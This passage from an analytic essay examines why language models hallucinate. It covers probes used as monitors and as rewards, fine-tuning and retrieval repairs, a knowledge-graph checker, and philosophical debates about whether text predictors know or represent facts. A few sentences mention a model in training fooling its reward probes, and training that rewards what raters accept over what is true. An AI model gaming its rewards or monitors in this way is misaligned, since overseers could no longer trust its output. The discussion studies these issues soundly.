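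The probes worked almost as well on text that other models had written, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original. The researchers conclude that the probes detect general signs of factuality. A more modest explanation is that they detect whether the model recognizes a name. Either way, much of the signal can't come from the process of making something up, since the model reading the text hadn't written it.

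The probes also target invented items and are less suited to detecting false relations between real ones. They could easily miss the error in "Obama was born in Chicago" because both names are real.

### Using probes as rewards

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used probes to train a model as well as to monitor it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

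1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model has to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. Two more probes score the retraction or correction. They read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to fool them.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores.

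Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the probes' training data. Using the probes as rewards cost about $3,800 in computing, versus an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. With insertion, the number of claims per answer fell from about 64 to 59, so some of that 35-point gain may come from the model being more cautious. The original model, without any reinforcement learning, also improved by roughly 30% when the researchers added the monitor and inserted its corrections.

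The probes were nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own ratings at choosing successful corrections from 256 attempts. Since both methods relied on the same model, its activity contained information missing from its ratings. But as with the probe in *Inside-Out*, the probes' training on labeled answers may explain some of the gap.

The corrections are more informative about the cause. The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model replaced 22% of those with accurate claims. It retracted another 36% and mishandled the rest. Prasad and colleagues gave the model no documents at that point, so apart from lucky guesses, the accurate replacements must have come from its weights. In those cases the model had the fact but didn't use it the first time. A successful retraction doesn't show whether the model had the fact.

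### Training on more facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more, though it should help if models hallucinate because they lack facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share that contained facts it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate about things it had known before rose roughly linearly.

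This can happen even when the new facts are true, so bad data can't be the explanation. Several other explanations are possible. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments suggest that new associations interfere with old ones in the MLP layers, which would be a failure of storage. But fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts might also teach a model to answer when it hasn't stored the answer.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two later findings. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data, which points to a learned habit. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which points to associations that spread too widely. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites evidence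 that fine-tuning only on questions a model can probably already answer preserves its accuracy better than fine-tuning on the full set.

Developers can still add knowledge through training, as Allen-Zhu and Li did in pretraining with varied biographies. Their experiment also tests the cause better than most repairs do, because the single and varied biographies contained the same facts. The errors that variety removed therefore came from how the model had stored the facts, not from missing data. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, both the facts and the stage of training were new to the model, so it is harder to tell which mechanism was responsible.

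### Looking facts up

Another repair, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) tested retrieval on questions about US rivers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% correctly from memory and 89.5% with five retrieved passages. They ran each condition only once, on different numbers of questions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. They also cite Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated in 17–33% of cases. Those tools used older models, so the rates may be lower now.

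Retrieval should help whichever account is right. If the fact was absent from the weights, the retrieved passage supplies it, and if the model had stored the fact but couldn't recall it, the passage makes recall unnecessary. On the prediction account, the passage also makes the right answer a more probable continuation. The improvement from 50.1% to 89.5% is therefore useful to users but is weak evidence about why the model failed without retrieval.

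We could learn more about the cause from the errors that remain. If the search missed the right passage, the model may still have lacked the fact, but if the passage was in the prompt, missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov's accuracy figures don't separate these cases.

When models had to choose between two scientists, adding full profiles of both to the prompt removed nearly all the errors. The few that remained occurred even though the right information was in the prompt. Most of the errors that disappeared must have arisen because the models had to get the information from their weights.

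### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested the "Licensing Oracle", a system that checks a model's answers after the model produces them. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "this river has its mouth in that lake". The graph contains about 118,000 statements, mainly from DBpedia, which extracts structured data from Wikipedia. The system converts each of the model's claims into the same form, then checks whether the graph supports it and whether it obeys certain rules (for example, a river's source must be higher than its mouth). If a claim fails, the system abstains.

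With this checker and retrieval from the graph, accuracy was 89.1%, about the same as with ordinary retrieval. But the system gave no false answers to questions that the graph couldn't support, and its abstention precision was 1.0. On a second set of 595 questions, about philosophers, accuracy was 89.0% and the other two results were the same.

Abstention precision is defined as

abstention precision = (abstentions on claims the graph doesn't support) / (all abstentions)

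The checker abstains when the graph doesn't support a claim, and abstention precision counts an abstention as appropriate under the same condition, so the score has to be 1.0 as long as the graph is consistent with its own rules. If we replaced the language model with a program that paired rivers and lakes at random, the checker would block nearly everything and accuracy would collapse, but abstention precision would still be 1.0. The score therefore describes only the checker. Even blocking a true statement about a creek would count as an appropriate abstention if the creek were missing from the graph.

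The system could still be valuable, because ordinary retrieval gave wrong answers to about one question in ten and the checker seems to have turned errors like these into abstentions. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the graph and of the step that extracts claims. Language models had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, and the evaluation assumed that the system extracted every claim perfectly. The checker also rejected only half of the claims that broke its logical rules.

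*Incentives or Ontology?*, by the same researchers, uses these results to argue that hallucination comes from the transformer's architecture. They say that models kept hallucinating when encouraged to abstain and stopped only when an outside system enforced the truth. But an outside check can catch errors whatever their cause. If a colleague checked a clerk's writing against the same graph and deleted every unsupported statement, none would be published, but we would learn nothing about why the clerk made them.

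The experiments also don't test whether incentives could have worked, because none of them involved training a model with a reward that penalized errors. The closest was fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on examples that answered "I don't know". By the paper's measure, 56.7% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, which the paper calls barely better than chance, but chance would be 50% only if half the questions called for abstaining. Fine-tuning the same model on the correct answers lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%, even though it seems to have been tested on the same questions it was trained on. The drop looks more like a problem with the training than a limit of transformers.

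### Repairs that can tell the accounts apart

A successful repair supports one explanation of hallucination only if the repair would probably have failed under the other explanations. Memory editing and retrieval can work whatever caused the error, because they supply the right answer. A checker can too, because it blocks any answer it can't verify.

Repairs that add no information about the fact are better tests of whether the model had already stored it. Simhi and colleagues' steering vector, for example, corrected a larger share of the errors on questions the models could answer than on questions they always got wrong, which suggests that the models had stored the answers to the first group. Gemma's unaided corrections and the facts that models recall only after thinking support the same view. The representation account therefore explains something about these errors that a gap in the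 training text cannot.

By the same reasoning, the prediction account should hold for facts that were missing from training. If a birthday never appeared there, steering, thinking or rewording can't reliably produce it, so the model must get it from an outside source or abstain to avoid an error. However, a failed repair is weaker evidence than a successful one.

When fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model err more, the extra errors could come from damaged memories or from a habit of answering. To test this, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same unfamiliar questions, giving one copy the true answers and the other "I don't know". If the second copy then abstained on other questions it couldn't answer, but still answered the ones it could, that would favor habit. If both copies lost facts they had previously recalled, even when tested with the original source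 text, that would favor damaged memories.

For Kalai's birthday, we could compare repairs that supply the date with repairs that don't. If a web page stating the date fixed the answer, but steering, rewording and thinking all failed, the date was probably missing from the weights. That wouldn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a date when told to answer only if it knew.

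## Whether a text predictor can know anything

Kalai and his colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew it. Some researchers would say this instruction made no sense, because a system trained to predict text doesn't know anything. If they are right, the system has no knowledge that could be missing or mistaken, and the representation account describes something that doesn't exist.

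### The octopus and the encyclopedia

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave a well-known argument that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells their thought experiment. Two English-speaking castaways on neighboring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at finding patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Any meaning in the replies comes from the people who read them. A model trained only on text is in roughly the same position as the octopus.

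Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never notice the octopus. This makes the argument harder to test, because no answer could count for or against it. It also makes the argument less useful for explaining hallucinations, because an octopus that got everything right would lack meaning just as much as one that invented birthdays, so the lack of meaning can't explain why some answers are true and others false.

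The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that hallucination is all such models do has the same problem. It is a good reminder that a model produces true and false answers by the same process. But if every output is a hallucination, we need another word for the false ones, and we still have to explain why the model produced them.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asks whether "know" is the right word for what a language model does. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob answers because he wants Alice to learn something, and he could check a map or ask someone else. The chatbot is built around a model that assigns a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan argues that this differs from knowing where Burundi is, because the model also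 assigns a high probability to "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", which doesn't state a fact.

He adds that a model completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong on the Moon in the same way as one about Frodo returning to the Shire, although only the first concerns the real world. That is true of the output, but the model may still distinguish the two internally. Texts about real people continue differently from texts about fictional ones, so a model that made the distinction would predict better.

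Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he denies that either literally knows or believes anything as a person does. Most of the representation account needs only this kind of stored knowledge. An encyclopedia can omit a birthday, print the wrong one, or put the right one where no reader will find it. Only the remaining kind of knowledge failure, in which the model doesn't detect that it lacks the fact, involves an ability that encyclopedias don't have.

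In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he thinks the word "belief" fits a system better as the system gains abilities. Many readers had taken him to mean that language models are "just" predictors and could never have beliefs, a reading he rejects. He suggests that the word originally applies to situations like one in which someone checks whether a pot is full of water and changes what they say as a result. A bare model can't do anything like that, but a chatbot that searches the web, runs code or controls a robot comes closer. His objection to the word therefore applies most strongly to answers that a model produces from its weights alone, which are the ones in dispute here.

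Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) call ChatGPT's output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may be telling the truth. Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead about what one is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to produce convincing text and not to represent the world.

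Several philosophers have replied to Hicks and his co-authors. Routledge (*Has the world gone botshit crazy*, 2025) argues that earlier replies by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan did not fully meet the argument on its own terms. Routledge objects that the bullshit charge has implausible implications, is incoherent in its broader aims, and makes it harder to reduce the harms of AI in education. Routledge also thinks we can learn something from the charge's failure about what language models are for. The argument's weak point seems to be its view of that purpose. "Not designed to represent the world" fairly describes next-token prediction, but developers also train assistants to give accurate answers, and a system shaped by that training is not simply indifferent to truth.

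### A premise-by-premise case against knowledge

The fullest recent argument of this kind is in *Incentives or Ontology?*, by Ackermann and Emanuilov. Its main steps are:

1. Training rewards a model for continuing text coherently, and truth plays no part in the objective.
2. The model's internal vectors reflect which words occur together. "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" lie close together because texts mention them together, so the vectors capture relations among words, not among things.
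3. The model therefore doesn't represent the world. What looks like knowledge is a dense region of learned patterns, and what looks like uncertainty is a sparse one.
4. The model must always produce a continuation. Nothing in the architecture allows it to withhold one.
5. In a sparse region, the model can't distinguish a rare pattern from missing information. It has only a weak signal to continue from, and fills the gap with something plausible.
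6. "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, which the model produces in contexts that resemble those where it appeared in training.
7. Rewards can therefore make the phrase more common, but they can't teach the model when it is warranted. Only an outside check can do that.

The first premise is correct for pretraining. The second and third are philosophical, and *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) bases them on the work of Martin Heidegger. For Heidegger, things have meaning through their place in people's lives, so we first encounter a hammer as something to build with. Our sense of time, our moods and our concern for what happens to us shape this understanding. A transformer has only the relations among words in text that people have written, and Ackermann and Emanuilov call these relations a "flat" space.

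In Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example, a user tells a model that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo about celestial motion and asks how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. The model may respond with a fluent story about Galileo's telescope, although Aristotle died more than 1,800 years before Galileo was born. According to Ackermann and Emanuilov, people reject the story because historical order is part of how they understand the world.

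But a person with a good sense of time could still believe the story if they didn't know roughly when each man lived. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly. If so, the model in their example failed to use facts it had stored, which is the kind of error the representation account describes. The models that chose the wrong scientist despite answering both factual questions correctly made a similar error.

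Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, but they say this is because later training and retrieval hide the flatness without removing it. This makes the theory difficult to refute, because they can explain away correct answers while counting errors as evidence. They also claim that models only recycle traces of human reasoning, and predict that they will fail once a problem departs from familiar patterns. That prediction is easier to test, and it is hard to reconcile with the models that contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026.

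### Can a transformer tell when to abstain?

The fourth premise is true but adds little to the argument. A model must always output something, but that output can be "I don't know." The argument therefore depends on the fifth and sixth premises, according to which nothing inside the model can indicate when to give that answer.

In its general form, that denial conflicts with the evidence on internal signals. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport but named Michael Jordan's, and altering features linked to familiar names changed this behavior. A defender of the sixth premise could reply that the name is part of the context and that unusual names resemble those the model has learned to refuse. Cheang and colleagues' results make this reply less convincing. After their refusal training, Llama declined most new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but far fewer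 of those it had answered correctly. The questions all came from the same few types, so their wording can't explain the difference, and the model must have used something about how it processed each name.

Ackermann and Emanuilov could also reply that these signals indicate sparse patterns, not ignorance. But to abstain well, a model only needs a signal that correlates with being wrong. Failing to recognize a name is also only a sign of ignorance, yet it usually stops people from inventing a birthday for that person.

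The fifth premise holds for some errors. The same Llama model refused questions that led to associated hallucinations no more often than questions it answered correctly, because in both cases it was recalling something closely tied to the name. Better rewards would therefore do little to prevent these hallucinations. But in Ackermann and Emanuilov's terms, these errors come from dense regions. Their theory places hallucinations in sparse regions, where models seem best able to detect that something is missing.

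The two papers also concede more to the incentive account than their conclusions suggest. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* lists fine-tuning among the causes of hallucination, because it rewards polished answers and penalizes refusals. *Incentives or Ontology?* accepts that incentives may reduce how often models guess. Their remaining claim, that incentives can't eliminate hallucination, is much easier to defend, but it doesn't show that models have no internal basis for abstaining.

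### What it takes to be wrong

Ackermann and Emanuilov write that transformers "do not misrepresent the world, they do not represent it at all". The second half of this claim implies the first, because only something that represents can misrepresent. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't be mistaken. If smoke from a theater's smoke machine leads someone to believe there is a fire, the person is the one who is mistaken.

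Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan have tried to explain how a state inside a system can be correct or incorrect without anyone interpreting it. An influential answer, which Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, appeals to functions that come from past selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, which explains why hearts still exist. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent when they respond to an edge that isn't there, as in the Kanizsa triangle illusion.

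On this view, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so, and if the system uses it because of that information. Without the last two conditions, almost everything would represent something, because every effect carries some information about its cause.

Suppose that DeepSeek-V3's weights linked Kalai to 3 July, and that training had kept this link because it seemed to represent a fact about him. The link would then be a misrepresentation, and the model would literally have stored the wrong date. If the model instead spread its probability evenly over the calendar, it would have no state that assigned Kalai a birthday. The false statement would appear only when the software picked a date. A theory of representation can therefore allow for both kinds of hallucination.

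### How a model trained on text could refer to the world

Whether a language model has any states of the first kind depends on how text could connect it to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can make this connection without cameras or a robot body.

Their first condition is that a state carries information about the world. People write about what they have seen, done and learned, so their text carries such information. The connection to the world is indirect, but the same is true of many of our own thoughts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model is also connected to the world indirectly, through what people have written.

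The selection condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction seems to select only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this immediate function from further functions that a model may fulfil by predicting text. When developers train an assistant to give accurate answers, its success depends partly on facts about the world. States that persist through this training because they help the model answer correctly acquire the function of carrying information about the world. A state with this function fails at it when it leads to a false answer.

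One difficulty is that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, so training might select for states that track what raters will accept rather than what is true. Training follows the truth more closely when developers compare answers with a checked list, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Another difficulty is that post-training can cover only a small fraction of the facts in a model's weights. Probably no rater has checked an answer about the bassist who helped to form Love and Money. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that training selects a general mechanism for retrieving facts, and that each stored fact gets its function from that mechanism. This reply seems reasonable, but much of the argument depends on it.

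They make a more cautious claim about pretraining alone. A model trained only on the moves of the board game Othello develops an internal record of the board, because tracking the board helps it predict legal moves. Prediction seems to have selected for states that are about the board, not just the text. But they don't think a model's states are about some part of the world just because its vectors mirror that part's structure. Models arrange color words much as colors are arranged by similarity, for example, but one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

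Pretraining may give a model states that represent what its training text says, rather than the world or nothing at all. The experiments with invented biographies fit this possibility. The employers in those biographies never existed, so no state in the models could represent a real person's job. Training still kept the link between a name and an employer because it helped the model predict the text, and that link could be right or wrong about the biographies. Accuracy training may be what lets some of those states be right or wrong about the world.

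Readers of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the published version of their paper (2026) raised the familiar objection that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. The comparison partly helps the paper's case. A broken thermometer gives a wrong reading even though no thermometer understands anything, so being wrong doesn't require understanding. But a thermometer gets its function from the people who make and use it, and critics say the same of language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that language models' states and outputs can be about the world, not that the models understand or know anything.

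In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference to things in the world is the kind of grounding that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. He also lists the alternatives that Coelho Mollo and Millière reject, including a link to a knowledge base. This is a problem for Ackermann and Emanuilov, who say that their Licensing Oracle supplies the grounding that transformers lack. The Oracle's graph comes mainly from Wikipedia, and its entries are symbols related to other symbols. If text written by people can't connect a transformer to rivers, it is hard to see how a database extracted from the same text could. Even without grounding, the Oracle may still be a better fact-checker, because its records are explicit and easy to search.

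### Four conditions for belief

A state can be about the world without being a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions for a representation that works like belief. With such a representation, a model internally marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses the mark to decide what to output. Storing facts is not enough, because an encyclopedia does that without using any mark of their truth.

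Their conditions come in degrees:

- **Accuracy:** the marks should mostly be right on settled questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** they should be logically consistent. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the marks should work across subjects, from cities to numbers.
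- **Use:** the marks should affect what the model outputs in the way that beliefs would.

Herrmann and Levinstein show why one condition is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity, with over 80% accuracy on common facts stated without negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as consistent as one that tracks truth.

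To test whether a model uses the supposed mark, researchers can change it and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. For example, a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain should recommend something else if an intervention makes it treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) altered internal directions associated with truth and then asked a model whether statements were true. Herrmann and Levinstein cite this experiment but caution that nobody has a comprehensive test, because a belief can affect behavior in many ways. Wang and Veitch's result is another reason for care, since edits to randomly chosen parts of a model sometimes made it as truthful as targeted edits did.

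By these standards, the evidence on hallucination is mixed. Probes predict errors well on trivia, which favors accuracy, but they generalize only between similar tasks, which counts against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction associated with truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model might track truth with different mechanisms for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth that a probe could detect across all subjects. They also allow that perhaps no model meets these standards, in which case they think it would be unhelpful to speak of belief.

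The evidence for stored facts is much stronger than the evidence for beliefs. A model can reproduce a band's history and answer reworded questions about it without marking any of it as true. This matters for hallucination because a general mark of truth, unlike a signal for missing facts, would help a model catch errors about familiar subjects, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

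Shanahan claimed in a 2022 paper that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything because, at a fundamental level, all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this infers how a system works from what its goal is. Evolution favored humans who had more surviving descendants, not humans who believed truths, but people still track the truth in some areas because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

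The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction between the task a system performs and the procedure it uses. Two calculators can both add, one by looking up each sum in a large table and the other by adding column by column and carrying digits. Saying that they add fully describes their task but not their procedures. Their errors might show which procedure each one uses, because the first calculator would fail on sums missing from its table, however easy, and the second would fail wherever carrying went wrong.

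Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model on a single biography of each person and another on varied biographies of each. The second answered many more questions correctly. Both models predict the next token, so that description can't explain the difference.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) argue that reasoning similar to that behind the label "next-token predictor" should lead us to further descriptions of what a language model does. A model performs arithmetic on lists of numbers, so someone could insist that it is just a number cruncher. We call it a next-token predictor because its training objective and pattern of rewards make that description more informative.

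These arguments answer one objection to the claim that models track truth, but they don't show that any model does. The training objective also limits how closely a model tracks truth. If most texts repeat a popular misconception, a model predicts them better by giving a higher probability to the misconception than to the correction. The model might also represent the truth, but only to the extent that doing so helps it predict other text. Evolution similarly left people with false beliefs where those beliefs did little harm.

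### Where the two descriptions still disagree

Prediction is the task a model performs and storage is part of how it does so, so the two descriptions usually don't compete. Someone who dislikes the word "knowledge" can often describe the same behavior without it. When a model gives the right dates for Galileo in answer to one question but doesn't take them into account when answering another, Ackermann and Emanuilov say that the first prompt directs attention to a region where dates matter. A defender of the representation account says that the model stored the dates and failed to use them. Both would expect a reminder about dates to help, so their explanations differ in little more than vocabulary.

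The two views make different predictions about abstention. Training a model to say "I don't know" should make it refuse mainly where it would have been wrong if it has an internal basis for recognizing gaps in its knowledge, and more or less indiscriminately if it doesn't. The results so far favor the prediction of selective refusal for unassociated hallucinations and of indiscriminate refusal for associated ones.

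They also disagree about what a stored fact is supposed to match. Suppose a web page gives the wrong birthday for someone and a model faithfully reproduces it. The model has made no mistake if its states are only about text, but it has misrepresented the person's birthday if they are about the world. *HalluLens* and the definitions based on real-world facts disagree about the same case. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the answer depends on the model's history, so the same stored date might be a correct record of the text in a base model but an error about the world in an assistant trained for accuracy.

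### What to call a false answer

Each popular label for these errors implies something about what is inside the model. "Hallucination" suggests that the model normally perceives the world and that its perception has failed. Hicks and his co-authors object to the word because a model answering from its weights perceives nothing. In AI research, however, the word has become a technical term, and most definitions of it don't mention perception.

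Calling a model's output "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense leaves open whether the model knows anything, since a bullshitter may know the truth and not care. The term applies to true answers as well as false ones, so it describes an attitude to truth and doesn't explain the errors. It suits a base model better than an assistant such as GPT-5-mini, because most of the questions GPT-5-mini declined were ones it would have got wrong.

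The blogger Scott Alexander proposes another label in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026). At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions, but he never wrote "John Smith" when a test asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico. That guess had perhaps a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right, which was better than leaving the answer blank, but it would have embarrassed him. Shame doesn't stop language models from guessing, and training has rewarded them for it trillions of times. He therefore thinks a model starts out hallucinating 100% of the time, and the interesting question is why it ever stops. His answer is that developers reduce the rate in post-training.

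Alexander's label assumes more self-knowledge than the others, because he says the model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. He first planned to call the errors lies, but friends persuaded him that a model with no better answer isn't lying. As evidence, he cites features related to deception that are active during hallucinations, but a feature's label is only a rough guide to what activates it. His account fits the example of Kalai's birthday well, since the model's answers varied between attempts, but it fits poorly when a model repeats an error with high certainty, because nothing suggests that the model is guessing.

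Alexander also says that training doesn't punish wrong guesses. Some Astral Codex Ten readers correctly objected that the pretraining loss penalizes a model for giving the right token too little probability. Alexander then calls hallucination a failure of alignment, in which models do what training rewarded instead of what users want. This conclusion is close to the incentive account, and it still holds after the correction if the rewards responsible are those of post-training. It also doesn't require models to "understand the game", as he puts it, because rewards can shape a system's habits without that understanding.

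One of those readers argued for the term "confabulation", which psychologists and neurologists use for false memories produced without intent to deceive. The reader quoted Gilboa and Moscovitch, who call it "honest lying" because the patient doesn't know the memory is false. Using the term assumes a memory system that normally works and sometimes fills a gap with an invention. The reader also cited brain-imaging studies in which true and false recollections produced different activity even when people endorsed both equally. If the same holds for language models, a probe could detect an error without the model being aware of it in any useful sense. A successful probe is therefore not enough to support Alexander's claim that models know they are guessing.

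Confabulation is a good name for errors such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, where a real association produces a confident falsehood. It is less apt when a model has stored nothing about a person and picks among dates that are about equally likely, which is a guess. Neither "confabulation" nor "guess" suits a model that can name the club that hosted the first Oasis gig but can't name the band when asked about the club. Another reader compared some errors to blurting out the wrong answer and remembering the right one a moment later. People usually call that a slip, and only this comparison assumes the speaker had the answer all along.
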